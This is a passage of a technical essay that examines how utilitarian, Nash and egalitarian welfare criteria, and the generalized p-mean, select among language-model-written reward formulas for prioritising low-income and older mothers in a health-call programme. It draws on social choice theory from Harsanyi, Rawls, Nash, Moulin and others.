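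The proof also requires every score to be positive, but the simulator scorer's formula doesn't ensure this. A candidate that matches the default on a clause scores zero, and one that does worse scores below zero, as L does with −4. For L, the bounds would require a number that is at least −3.6 (0.9 times the true score) and at most −4.4 (the true score divided by 0.9), which is impossible. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a pool that contains a candidate with a zero or negative score.

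One remedy is to score each candidate by its reward divided by the default's, without subtracting anything. If the yardsticks are positive, these scores will be too, and the bound applies again, but it is weak. G's scores would be 1.12 and 1.11, which average 1.115. When α is 0.9, the bound guarantees only that the selected candidate averages at least 0.81 × 1.115, or about 0.90, while the default policy scores 1. The adjudicator could therefore select a candidate worse than the default without violating the bound. To rule that out, α would have to be at least about 0.95.

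The bound also doesn't cover formulas that the language model never wrote. If G were missing from the pool and the scorer made no errors, the utilitarian criterion would select F, which has a sum of 22 and a gain of only 2% for older women. The bound on the loss would correctly be zero, because F would have the highest sum in the pool. Any loss from G's absence would come from the generator, so better scoring couldn't reduce it, though more rounds or more varied prompts might.

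### Giving one clause more weight

So far both clauses have counted equally. A user who cares more about one of them can attach an importance weight to each clause, and the utilitarian criterion then selects the candidate with the highest weighted sum:

w₁ × (score on clause 1) + w₂ × (score on clause 2)

With a weight of 2 on the low-income clause and 1 on the older clause, F gets 42 and G gets 35, so F wins. With the weights reversed, H wins with 37 against G's 34. L and J are dominated, so they can't win with any positive weights.

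The size of a weight is a poor guide to its effect. With a weight of 1 on the older clause, F overtakes G once the weight on the low-income clause passes 1.125. That small change cuts the gain for older women from 11% to 2%. In the other direction, H replaces G only once the weight on the older clause passes 1.5. Between those points, G stays selected. The switching points depend on which formulas are in the pool, so it helps to compare the winners under several sets of weights before choosing one.

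Verma and colleagues write out only the utilitarian version and say that weights are easy to add to a social welfare function. However, multiplying scores by their weights does not work for the other two criteria. Suppose one candidate scores 6 for low-income women and 12 for older women, and another scores 12 and 6. A user gives the low-income clause a weight of 2 and expects the second candidate to win. Under the Nash criterion, doubling the low-income scores doubles both products, so the candidates remain tied. Raising those scores to the power of the weight instead gives products of 432 and 864, and the second candidate wins. Under the egalitarian criterion, doubling the low-income scores makes the lower scores 12 for the first candidate and 6 for the second, so the adjudicator selects the first, which does less for low-income women. Dividing by the weight instead gives lower scores of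 3 and 6, and the second candidate wins.

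## What the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian criteria each give up

In the earlier example, the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian criteria all selected G, which was good for both groups. They disagree over three new invented candidates for the same request, "prioritise low-income mothers and older mothers". Each score is now a group's utility divided by its utility under the default policy, so 1.00 means no change and every score is positive.

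| Candidate | Low-income clause | Older clause | Sum | Product | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.60 | 0.95 | 2.55 | 1.52 | 0.95 |
| B | 1.30 | 1.20 | 2.50 | 1.56 | 1.20 |
| C | 1.22 | 1.21 | 2.43 | 1.48 | 1.21 |

The utilitarian criterion selects A, which has the highest sum. Low-income women gain 60%, but older women are 5% worse off than under the default policy, although they were a priority in the request. The egalitarian criterion selects C, which has the highest minimum. Compared with B, C scores 0.08 lower for low-income women and 0.01 higher for older women. The Nash criterion selects B, which has the highest product. B's sum is 0.05 below A's, and its minimum is 0.01 below C's.

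In *Cardinal Welfarism*, a textbook chapter on rules that compare people's welfare numerically, Moulin writes that utilitarians and egalitarians are "advocating different kinds of sacrifices". Utilitarians can sacrifice one party to raise total welfare, while egalitarians can sacrifice much of the total to help whoever has least.

The egalitarian criterion ranks candidates only by their lowest score, however far the other scores exceed it. A candidate with scores of 2.00 and 1.22 would beat C, despite being far more lopsided. Verma and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the criterion ensures one clause will not be prioritised over another.

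### One formula for all three

The three criteria are settings of a single formula, the generalized p-mean. For ℓ clauses with scores s₁ to s_ℓ, it is

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + s_ℓ^p) / ℓ)^(1/p)

At p = 1, this is the ordinary average, which ranks candidates in the same order as the sum. At p = 0, the exponent 1/p is undefined, so we use the limit as p approaches 0. Because s^p is close to 1 + p ln s for very small p, that limit is the geometric mean, which for two clauses is the square root of the product.

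As p falls towards minus infinity, the p-mean approaches the lowest score. At p = −10, A's scores of 1.60 and 0.95 become 0.009 and 1.67 when raised to the power p, so the higher score barely affects the p-mean. A's p-mean is then 1.02, and it falls to 0.957 at p = −100.

| Candidate | p = 1 | p = 0 | p = −1 | p = −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.275 | 1.233 | 1.192 | 0.950 |
| B | 1.250 | 1.249 | 1.248 | 1.200 |
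| C | 1.215 | 1.215 | 1.215 | 1.210 |

A candidate's p-mean never rises as p falls, and it falls furthest for candidates with uneven scores. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) uses the first property to search for policies that do well across the whole range of p. Values are comparable only within a column, so A's drop from 1.275 to 0.950 doesn't show that the egalitarian criterion produces less welfare.

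As p falls from 1, A wins until about 0.39, B wins from there to about −57, and C wins below that. In this pool, nearly every moderate value of p therefore gives the same choice as the Nash criterion, and only very negative values give the egalitarian choice.

Moulin shows that only this family of formulas meets the following conditions. Higher scores count as better, the order of the clauses doesn't matter, and small changes in the scores don't cause jumps in the ranking. If two candidates have the same score on a clause, that score doesn't affect how they compare, so the rule must add up separate terms, one for each clause. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so each term must be a power of the score or its logarithm.

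The last condition is the Pigou–Dalton principle. It requires that moving welfare from someone better off to someone worse off never makes the outcome worse, provided the total stays the same and the gap narrows. This limits the family to values of p up to 1. Moving 0.05 from B's higher score to its lower one gives (1.25, 1.25). The sum stays at 2.50, the product rises from 1.56 to 1.5625, and the minimum rises from 1.20 to 1.25. At p = 2, however, the even split counts as slightly worse. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2026) notes that raising p beyond 1 increasingly favours high scores, until only the highest counts.

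For a typical request, these conditions narrow the choice of criterion less than they seem to. With only two clauses, the condition about equal scores adds nothing to the requirement that higher scores are better, so it supports the p-mean only if the same rule must also handle longer requests. The Pigou–Dalton principle can't rank A, B and C, because their sums all differ. The principle also means something different when the scores belong to clauses rather than people, because moving 0.05 from a large group's score to a small group's changes the number of good weeks.

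### Rates of exchange

The setting of p determines how much one group may lose for the sake of another. To find the rate, it helps to replace the p-mean with a simpler expression that gives the same ranking. For any finite p other than 0, that is the sum of s^p / p over the clauses, and for p = 0 it is the sum of ln s. The slope of s^p / p is s^(p−1), and the slope of ln s is 1/s, which is the same expression at p = 0. A small gain on a clause with score s therefore counts in proportion to

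s^(p−1)

At p = 1 this is always 1, so a gain of 0.01 for one group makes up for a loss of 0.01 for the other, whatever their scores. At p = 0 it is 1/s, so the product treats equal percentage changes as equal. A scores 1.60 for low-income women and 0.95 for older women, a ratio of about 1.68, so a small gain for older women makes up for a loss about 1.68 times as large for low-income women. The table gives this rate for each candidate at several settings of p.

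| Setting | At A (1.60, 0.95) | At B (1.30, 1.20) | At C (1.22, 1.21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p = 0 | 1.68 | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| p = −1 | 2.84 | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| p = −10 | 309 | 2.41 | 1.09 |

As p falls further, the rates grow without limit. At minus infinity, no gain on the higher-scoring clause can make up for any loss on the lower-scoring one, even when the two scores are almost equal.

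Moving from A to B lowers low-income women's score by 0.30 and raises older women's by 0.25, so the sum falls and the utilitarian criterion ranks A higher. The same changes are a 19% loss and a 26% gain, so the product rises and the Nash criterion ranks B higher. Moving from B to C involves a loss eight times as large as the gain. Because the scores are already close, even a p of −10 gives the lower one only a little extra weight, and the trade looks poor at almost every setting. The egalitarian criterion still selects C because the minimum rises, and it would have done so for a gain of 0.001.

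### A compromise that no weighted sum selects

A user who dislikes the utilitarian choice might try to correct it with importance weights. Doubling the weight on the older clause does move the choice from A to B. But there are compromises that no weights can reach. Suppose a different pool contains

- P: 2.00 for low-income women, 1.00 for older women
- Q: 1.00 and 2.00
- M: 1.45 and 1.45

P doubles the utility of low-income women and does nothing for older women, while Q does the reverse. M gives both groups a substantial gain, and none of the three dominates another. If the low-income clause has weight w and the older clause has weight 1 − w, P scores 1 + w and Q scores 2 − w. These scores add up to 3, so at least one is 1.5 or more. M scores 1.45 for every w, so it never has the highest score.

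M has the highest product, 2.1025 against 2 for each of the others, and the highest minimum, 1.45 against 1, so the Nash and egalitarian criteria both select it. Kim, Moondra and colleagues point out that convex coverage sets, a standard way of giving decision-makers a shortlist of policies, are built using only weighted sums of the objectives. A shortlist built that way from this pool would leave M out. The Nash criterion would also pass over M if M scored 1.40 on both clauses, because its product would then be 1.96, below the 2 that P and Q each have.

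The sum has some merit here, because a planner who tossed a coin between P and Q would give each group an expected score of 1.50, more than M gives them. But the Social Choice Language Model returns a single formula, and after the toss one of the two groups gets nothing extra.

### Saying the same thing twice

Suppose a health worker writes "prioritise low-income mothers, older mothers and mothers in the highest age band". The last two clauses may describe the same women, and a system that splits the request mechanically would count their score twice. The sums become 3.50 for A, 3.70 for B and 3.64 for C, so the utilitarian choice moves from A to B. It would move to C if the clause appeared nine times. The Nash criterion still selects B after one repetition, but would switch to C if the clause appeared eight times. The egalitarian choice remains C because repeating a score does not change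 the minimum.

Moulin gives a similar example in which people share a room with a radio. Each person likes only one of five stations, and a manager divides the day among the stations. Maximising the sum of utilities means playing the most popular station all day. Maximising the minimum gives every station with at least one fan an equal share, however few fans it has. Maximising the product gives each station time in proportion to its number of fans, so if three people like one station and one person likes another, the first plays for three quarters of the day.

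He thinks none of these answers is always right. Proportional time makes sense when the listeners differ in musical taste. If the stations instead broadcast news from each listener's home town, equal time makes more sense, since each person needs the news. If the choice is which of five sinking boats to rescue, he expects nobody to hesitate to rescue the one with the most people on board.

In all three cases the numbers are counts of people, but the number of clauses in a request may only reflect how somebody phrased it. It is then an advantage that the egalitarian criterion ignores repetition. This would be a drawback if the clauses came from different health workers. Verma and colleagues suggest extending their system to requests from several users, and if nine out of ten users asked for priority for older women, most people would want the selection to reflect that.

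### A clause that nothing in the pool can serve

The egalitarian criterion has a different weakness, which is that it ignores every score except the lowest. A third clause might cover a group of women whom calls hardly help, with A, B and C all scoring 0.90 on it. Each candidate's sum would then rise by 0.90 and each product would be multiplied by 0.90, so neither ranking would change. But the minimum would be 0.90 for all three, so they would tie, and the adjudicator could return A even though C does much better on the lower of the other two scores.

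A slight difference on the third clause makes things worse. If A scored 0.91 on it and the others still scored 0.90, the egalitarian criterion would select A because of a 0.01 difference that could easily be simulation noise. The 0.26 difference between A and C on the older clause would have no effect. The sum would still select A, and the product would still select B.

A faulty yardstick that leaves out the state could have the same effect, since every candidate would score 1.00 on it. All candidates that improve on the default for the other clauses would then tie under the minimum.

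Even with only two clauses, a tie can also lead to the choice of a dominated candidate. Suppose the language model had written another formula, E, with scores of 1.50 and 1.21. E dominates C because it scores the same for older women and far higher for low-income women. But their minimum scores are equal, so a criterion that uses only the minimum might still select C.

The usual fix is leximin, which sorts each candidate's scores from lowest to highest and compares the lowest ones first. If these are equal, it compares the next lowest, and so on. E and C tie at 1.21, so E wins on the next lowest score, 1.50 to 1.22. A dominated candidate can never win under leximin, because the candidate that dominates it is ahead at the first place where their sorted scores differ.

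Leximin also breaks the exact tie at 0.90. The next lowest scores are 0.95 for A, 1.20 for B and 1.21 for C, so C wins again. Moulin illustrates this with a waste site that must go somewhere along a line with people living at every point. Someone will always live right next to the site, so the minimum is zero wherever it goes. Leximin breaks the tie by selecting the place where the fewest people live.

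Verma and colleagues' egalitarian criterion compares only the minimum score, but switching to leximin would take very little code. Leximin wouldn't help when A scores 0.91 on the third clause and the others score 0.90, because it compares the next-lowest scores only when the lowest are exactly equal. Treating scores that differ by less than the simulation error as ties might help there. A user could also drop a clause that none of the candidates can serve.

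### The case for the sum

Philosophers and economists have argued about these criteria for decades, nearly always as applied to people. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for maximising the sum of utilities. In the first, someone chooses between societies in which she has an equal chance of being anyone. If she maximises her expected utility, she picks the society with the highest average utility, which for a fixed population also has the highest sum.

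His second argument is a theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It assumes that individuals and society both rank risky prospects by expected utility. If society is also indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, its utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

Amartya Sen made a well-known objection to maximising the sum of welfare. If a disability means that one person gets half as much welfare from any income as another, maximising the sum gives the disabled person less income, on top of the disadvantage they already have. The default policy can do the same to a mother whom a call would help only slightly, as it did to the low-income older woman in the first section.

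Harsanyi replies that resources should go where they do the most good. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. He thinks common sense agrees with the utilitarian that the otherwise healthy patient should get the drug.

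The argument from equal chances doesn't support adding up scores across clauses, because the chooser might be any of the women, and the clauses cover groups of different sizes. Suppose the default policy produces 1,000 good weeks among low-income women and 4,000 among older women, with no overlap. A adds 600 weeks for the first group and takes 200 from the second, a net gain of 400. B adds 300 and 800, a total of 1,100, and C adds a total of 1,060. A woman with an equal chance of being anyone in these two groups would choose B, although A has the highest sum of scores. With an equal chance of being any woman in the programme, she would want the most good weeks overall, which is already the aim of the default policy.

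Harsanyi's theorem transfers better, since a planner with several objectives might accept its assumptions. But it doesn't determine which scale to add up. *Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* examines a long-running objection that the theorem's utilities describe choices under risk and may not measure well-being. A defender can reply that well-being has no other exact scale, but clause scores do have one, because they measure changes in good weeks. A planner could satisfy the theorem by adding up the logarithms of the scores, which is the Nash criterion, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the sum of scores to their product.

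### The case for the product

The product comes from bargaining theory. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asks what two equally skilled bargainers should expect from a deal, with each person's utility set at zero if they fail to agree. He assumes that they won't settle for a deal if another is better for both, and that identical positions lead to equal gains. He also assumes that removing options they wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the outcome. Each person's scale of utility is arbitrary, so doubling one person's utilities doesn't change which deal they reach.

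These assumptions lead to the deal with the highest product of gains.

1. Rescale both utilities so that the deal with the highest product is at (1, 1).
2. No other deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the bargainers could mix it with the deal at (1, 1) by lottery, and a mixture close to (1, 1) would have a product above 1.
3. All the possible deals therefore fit inside a large square that treats the two bargainers alike and has (1, 1) at the middle of its outer edge. If every point in the square were available, efficiency and equal treatment would make (1, 1) the solution.
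4. Removing the points that aren't really available leaves (1, 1) as the solution.

Maximizing the product of gains can lower their total, as one of Nash's examples shows. Bill and Jack barter several small objects. If Bill keeps his ball, he gains 14 from the rest of the trade and Jack gains 4. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack the ball, although it is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. This lowers the total from 18 to 17 but raises the product from 56 to 60, because Jack's gain grows by 25% while Bill's shrinks by 14%.

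Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, took the Nash product from bargaining theory and used it to judge social states. They replaced the outcome of a failed bargain with an "origin", one of the worst states for everybody, and showed that the product satisfies several rationality criteria for a social welfare function.

The main dispute is over the assumption about removed options, because an option that nobody would choose can still show how much one side might have hoped for. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of axioms leads to a different unique solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of their best possible gain. That may be a better account of bargaining. The objection matters less for an adjudicator that applies a fixed welfare function, because deleting a losing formula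 from the pool can't change which remaining formula has the highest value. Most users would probably want that, since the language model may have written the losing formula only by chance.

Other parts of Nash's argument fit clauses less well. Clauses don't bargain, and a pool of 20 formulas contains no lotteries. The second step of the proof fails for the pool of P, Q and M, because rescaling the gains to put M at (1, 1) moves P to about (1.38, 0.69), and P's gains then add up to more than 2. Later theorists have extended Nash's solution to sets of options with gaps like this.

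A bargainer can also refuse any deal that is worse than no deal, so Nash's solution would never leave older women below the default. The product of whole scores doesn't rule this out. If A's score for older women were 0.98 instead of 0.95, its product would be 1.568 and it would beat B, even though older women would still fall below the default. Like Nash's solution, the product is unaffected by scale, which is useful when clauses are measured in different units.

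### The case for the minimum

The egalitarian criterion draws most on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. He asked which principles people would choose for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position or talents. His answer includes the difference principle, a standard for judging institutions by how well the least advantaged people do under them. Rawls also gave a lexical version for breaking ties, which works like leximin.

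Harsanyi accepts the thought experiment but objects to the caution it seems to require. He imagines someone in New York choosing between a dull local job and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. A person who judged each option only by its worst outcome would have to refuse the Chicago job, however unlikely a crash was. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, had already called the standard for a fair distribution and the rule for choosing under uncertainty "two very different things" and given reasons for the first that don't depend on the second.

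That answers the point about the flight but not Harsanyi's examples about distribution. He argues that in the pneumonia case, the difference principle would require giving the antibiotic to the patient with cancer. It would also require spending money on a tiny improvement for the worst-off person even if many others had to go without higher education to pay for it. According to Harsanyi, Rawls accepts such results because he thinks that putting one person's interests second to a greater total treats that person merely as a means. Harsanyi answers that refusing someone a resource they had no prior right to isn't the same as using them, and that if it were, giving a trivial need priority over a serious one would be even worse.

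Rawls can also reply that his principle applies to the basic institutions of a society, whereas Harsanyi's strongest cases concern a single dose or a single course of training. But this reply limits how far Rawls can support the egalitarian criterion here, because a weekly call list is also a small decision.

Harsanyi's objection to absolute priority applies fully to clauses, as the step from B to C shows. Rawls's reasoning is harder to apply, because the clause with the lowest score may not belong to the worst-off group. Suppose that under the default policy low-income women are engaged for an average of 5 weeks out of 12, and older women for 9. Under A, the averages become 8.0 and 8.55. Under C, they become 6.1 and 10.89. Low-income women are engaged for fewer weeks than older women under both, and they do best under A. Someone who wanted to help the worse-off group as much as possible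 would therefore choose A, the utilitarian selection, while the egalitarian criterion selects C.

A simpler argument for the minimum is that someone who asks for priority for low-income mothers and older mothers has asked for both, so a large gain for one group doesn't fulfil the request for the other. This is a good reason to reject A, which leaves older mothers worse off than before, but a much weaker reason to prefer C to B, since B already gives both groups a gain of at least 20%.

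## Whether scores for different priorities can be compared

Both the sum and the minimum assume that a point means the same for low-income women as for older women. Suppose again that under the default policy low-income women are engaged for an average of 5 weeks out of 12, and older women for 9. Low-income women could then gain at most 140%, and older women at most 33%. A 20% gain would be a seventh of the possible improvement for low-income women but three fifths of it for older women, so it isn't obvious that the two gains are equivalent.

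Economists have the same difficulty with people's utilities, which have no natural unit. Amartya Sen addressed this by stating exactly which comparisons between people are meaningful. If two sets of numbers differ only in ways that carry no information, such as the choice of unit, a rule should rank the options the same way for both.

### Which changes of scale alter the choice

The candidates A (1.60, 0.95), B (1.30, 1.20) and C (1.22, 1.21) show how the three criteria respond when the scale changes.

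| Change to the scores | Sum selects | Product selects | Minimum selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C |
| Add 0.50 to every older-women score | A | A | A |
| Double every older-women score | B | B | A |
| Add 5 to every score on both clauses | A | A | C |
| Take the cube root of every score on both clauses | B | B | C |

Adding a constant to every score for one priority raises all the candidates' sums equally, so the utilitarian criterion, which picks the highest sum, still picks the same candidate. The Nash criterion picks the highest product, and its choice stays the same if one priority's scores are all doubled, because every product doubles. Either change can alter the egalitarian choice, which is the candidate whose lower score is highest, because it can change which priority has the lower score. The egalitarian choice stays the same when the same increasing function, such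 as a cube root, is applied to both priorities' scores, because this preserves the order of all the scores.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that the sum is the only rule that survives separate shifts and meets three other conditions. The rule must prefer an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. It must treat individuals alike, and its ranking of two options must depend only on the utilities in those two. Kevin Roberts, writing in 1980, called the assumption behind separate shifts cardinal unit comparability, meaning that we can compare gains between people but not levels.

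For two clauses the argument is short.

1. A's scores average 1.275. Compare A with an even candidate that scores 1.275 on both clauses.
2. Lower every low-income score by 0.325 and raise every older-women score by 0.325. A becomes (1.275, 1.275), and the even candidate becomes (0.95, 1.60), which is A with the clauses swapped.
3. Suppose the rule preferred A to the even candidate. After the shift it must still do so, which means preferring (1.275, 1.275) to the swapped version of A. But a rule that treats clauses alike considers the swapped version exactly as good as A, so it would also prefer the even candidate to A.
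4. That is a contradiction, and the opposite preference leads to one too. A and the even candidate must therefore tie, and the same holds for any candidate and its average. The rule can only rank candidates by their averages.

The same argument works for the product if we rescale instead of shifting. Multiplying the low-income scores by about 0.771 and the older-women scores by about 1.298 turns A into (1.233, 1.233), where 1.233 is the geometric mean of A's scores. The same rescaling turns a candidate that scores 1.233 on both priorities into A with its scores swapped. For positive scores, a rule whose ranking stays the same when each priority's scores are rescaled separately must therefore rank candidates by the product of their scores.

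d'Aspremont and Gevers also replaced separate shifts with the condition that the ranking survives any increasing change to everyone's utilities together. They added that people who are indifferent between all the options shouldn't influence the result, and they excluded the rule that always sides with the best-off. Only leximin, the version of the minimum that breaks ties by the next-lowest score, remains. The sum meets these two extra conditions as well, so the whole disagreement between the sum and leximin comes down to which comparisons are meaningful. A planner who can say "low-income women gained twice as much as older women" has a basis for the sum. One who can only say "older women are served worse" has a basis for leximin.

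d'Aspremont and Gevers reject the argument that leximin is preferable because it requires less information. They think that once any comparison between people is possible, the natural assumption is that both gains and levels are comparable. Roberts (2006) argues in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even when both are comparable, the available rules must ignore a range of concerns about distribution.

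The product also needs a zero with a fixed meaning. Adding 5 to every score changed its choice from B to A, even though both clauses' scores rose by the same amount. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that if a rule's ranking doesn't change when each clause is rescaled separately or when all clauses are shifted together, it also doesn't change when each clause is shifted separately. This is because rescaling, shifting and rescaling back moves each clause by a different amount. If the rule must also count an improvement for someone and rank two options without regard to the others, Arrow's result applies, and a single individual determines the ranking. The Nash criterion avoids this only because its zero is fixed. Every other setting of the p-mean except the sum and the minimum also needs a fixed zero.

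### What a percentage gain measures

The simulator scorer measures gains as percentages, which determines how much weight the sum gives to a good week under each clause. In the earlier example, low-income women have 1,000 good weeks under the default policy and older women have 4,000. One more good week adds 0.1 percentage points to the low-income score and 0.025 to the older-women score, so the sum counts a low-income woman's week four times as much. A planner might want to favour the group with fewer good weeks, but this ratio comes from dividing by each group's default total, regardless of the planner's preference.

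Even that ratio assumes that the yardstick formula for each clause counts only the intended women. Verma and colleagues print two formulas that the language model wrote for the same request to focus on agents with a low value of feature A, which has five levels. The first gives a good step a reward of 3 at the lowest level, 2.5 at the next and 2 at the rest. The second gives it 1 at the lowest level and 0 at the rest.

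The paper also reports the utility at each level under both policies. Switching from the first policy to the second raises utility on the lowest level from 113.20 to 177.84 and lowers it on the next from 137.07 to 54.76, with little change elsewhere. The switch is a gain of 57% by the second formula and a loss of about 1% by the first. Either formula could have been used to score this clause, and the adjudicator would have added its percentages to those of the other clause in the same way.

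A rating of 4 for low-income women may not represent as much help as a 4 for older women, although using the same 1-to-5 scale for every clause makes the ratings look more comparable. The result can also depend on whether the lowest grade is numbered 1 or 0, and there is no particular reason for a language model to use one rather than the other. Under the Nash criterion, which multiplies the ratings, 5 and 1 beat 2 and 2, by 5 to 4. If the same five grades ran from 0 to 4, the pairs would be 4 and 0 against 1 and 1, and the second would win.

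### Where zero lies

Subtracting the default doesn't change the order of the candidates under the sum or the minimum, because with two clauses every sum falls by 2 and every minimum by 1. It does affect the product, as a fourth candidate, D, shows. D scores 0.70 for low-income women and 0.65 for older women, so it leaves both groups far worse off than the default policy.

| Candidate | Scores as ratios | Product of ratios | Scores as gains | Product of gains |
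|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.60, 0.95 | 1.520 | 0.60, −0.05 | −0.030 |
| B | 1.30, 1.20 | 1.560 | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.060 |
| C | 1.22, 1.21 | 1.476 | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.046 |
| D | 0.70, 0.65 | 0.455 | −0.30, −0.35 | 0.105 |

Two negative gains multiply to a positive number, so a program that simply multiplied the gains would select D, the worst candidate for both groups. Making D's losses bigger would increase its lead. Taking the square root, as the p-mean formula requires, wouldn't help, because D would still have the highest value and A's value would not be a real number.

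The p-mean requires positive scores, but Verma and colleagues don't say how the adjudicator handles zero or negative gains, and their paper doesn't link to code that would settle it. They may have excluded such candidates, shifted the scores or multiplied them unchanged. In their tests with the simulator scorer, the Nash criterion performed almost as well as the utilitarian one, which suggests that formulas like D didn't often win. But losses were common, and in the synthetic tests with this scorer, the worse-served of the two priority groups averaged about 4% below the default under the Nash criterion.

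In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim and colleagues also require positive rewards, which they assume lie between a lower limit L > 0 and an upper limit U. Their bound on the number of policies needed to cover every setting of p grows with the logarithm of U/L, so it becomes useless as L approaches zero.

Where zero is set can change the Nash choice even when neither group loses. Suppose a new candidate, Z, scores 1.50 for low-income women and 1.05 for older women. Z beats B on the product of ratios (1.575 to 1.56), but B beats Z on the product of gains (0.06 to 0.025). The results differ because moving from B to Z cuts older women's utility by only 12.5% but cuts their gain over the default by three quarters.

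If the zero is set at another level z, the products are (1.30 − z)(1.20 − z) for B and (1.50 − z)(1.05 − z) for Z. B has the larger product when z is above 0.3, so the choice changes from Z to B when scores are counted from the default instead of from zero good weeks.

Another natural zero is the outcome if nobody received a call. It resembles the failed bargain in Nash's argument and Nakamura and Kaneko's "origin". Suppose that without calls each group would have 60% of its utility under the default. Measured from that zero, D's scores are 0.10 and 0.05 (product 0.005), and B's are 0.70 and 0.60 (product 0.42). B wins, and D comes last among the five candidates. Scores can't be negative on this scale as long as calls never do harm. But Verma and colleagues draw the effect of each call at random, and the average effect is negative for some combinations of features, so even this zero wouldn't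 guarantee positive scores in their simulations.

### When a losing candidate changes the winner

A common way to put unlike scores on one scale is to set the lowest score in the pool to 0 and the highest to 1, and to scale the others in proportion. The scaled scores then depend on the pool, so adding or removing a losing formula can change the winner even though the welfare function stays the same. In the next example, the candidate formulas X, Y and W have raw scores in different units on the two clauses, and a fourth candidate, V, is added later.

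| Candidate | Raw scores | Scaled without V | Sum | Scaled with V | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 2 | 1.00, 0.40 | 1.40 | 1.00, 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Y | 6, 5 | 0.60, 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.60, 0.25 | 0.85 |
| W | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| V | 0, 20 | – | – | 0, 1.00 | 1.00 |

Y wins the first contest. Adding V then stretches the scale of the second clause from 5 to 20, which shrinks Y's lead over X on that clause from 0.60 to 0.15. X now wins, although V loses and X and Y have not changed. The result is also perverse, because adding a formula that is excellent for the second clause makes the adjudicator select one that does worse on that clause.

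V only stretches a scale and leaves its zero in place, so it can't change the order of X and Y under the product. Removing W can change their order, because W sets the zero. Without W and V, the lowest scores are 6 and 2, so X gets (1, 0) and Y gets (0, 1). Both products are zero, so X and Y tie.

SCLM uses this scaling for its side-effect clauses, which are about keeping the spread of utility over some feature nearly unchanged or keeping total utility high. Clauses about priority groups keep their percentage gains. Verma and colleagues then combine the two kinds of score. If the best and worst candidates in a pool differ by 1% in total utility, they score 1 and 0, and in a sum that gap counts as much as doubling a priority group's utility, which is a gain of 1.00. The scaling also gives the worst candidate on each side-effect clause a score of zero, which the p-mean doesn't allow. Their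 main test of these clauses used the utilitarian criterion, which can handle zeros.

### What it costs to fix the scale

The simplest remedy is to set both ends of each clause's scale before the language model writes any formulas. If the second clause runs from 0 to 20, X wins with or without V. If it runs from 0 to 5, Y wins until V is added, and then V wins with a score of 4 on that clause. A new candidate can win, but it can't change which of the old ones ranks higher. But choosing 5 or 20 also decides between Y and X, just as an importance weight would. Someone therefore has to justify the endpoints, and a planner who finds it hard to state weights may find this no easier.

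People may also disagree about the right exchange rate. Suppose one health worker thinks a point for low-income women is worth 4 points for older women, and another thinks it is worth 1. The ordinary average is 2.5. If they state the rates the other way round, as 0.25 and 1, the average is 0.625, which implies a rate of 1.6. The geometric mean implies a rate of 2 either way. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, studies how to merge conflicting comparisons into one set. He finds that if ratios are meaningful, mild conditions require a multiplicative formula like this, though it may weight some people more than others. If only levels and differences are comparable, the merged set has to follow one person's comparisons.

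Another remedy is to divide each clause's gain by the largest gain the budget could produce for that clause alone. If calls could raise low-income women's utility by at most 80% and older women's by at most 25%, a 20% gain would score 0.25 for low-income women and 0.8 for older women.

| Candidate | Low-income fraction | Older fraction | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | −0.20 | 0.55 | −0.20 |
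| B | 0.375 | 0.80 | 1.175 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.275 | 0.84 | 1.115 | 0.275 |

B now has both the highest sum and the highest minimum. Older women previously had the lower score under every candidate, but they now have the higher score under B and C, because those candidates already give them most of what calls could achieve. Maximising the minimum of these fractions is also close to Kalai and Smorodinsky's bargaining solution, which makes the fractions equal.

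This scale doesn't depend on which other formulas are in the pool. It would add little computing time, because the loop that writes each yardstick already simulates the resulting policy. But that policy is only an estimate of the best possible one, because the language model may write a poor yardstick and the planner uses a heuristic. The scale also magnifies small differences for a group that calls hardly help. If the best attainable gain is 1%, a difference of half a percentage point counts as half the scale, even though it may be simulation noise.

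Rankings avoid the problem of units. Under the Borda count, each clause ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate below it. Applying an increasing function to each clause's scores, whether the same function for all clauses or a different one for each, doesn't change the result. But rankings discard all information about the size of gains, and Arrow's theorem makes it hard to do without that information. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way to escape the theorem is to use richer information, including comparisons between people.

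With only two clauses, rankings give little information once the sizes of the scores are discarded. If no candidate dominates another, the two clauses rank them in opposite orders. Low-income women's ranking is A, B, C and older women's is C, B, A, so each candidate gets 2 points, and a vote between any two is tied at one clause each. Adding a formula with scores of 1.25 and 1.10 breaks the tie in points. The new formula is worse than B on both clauses, but it beats C for low-income women and A for older women. B then wins with 4 points, against 3 each for A and C, only because the language model happened to write a worse version of B.

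## What the experiments found when the criterion was changed

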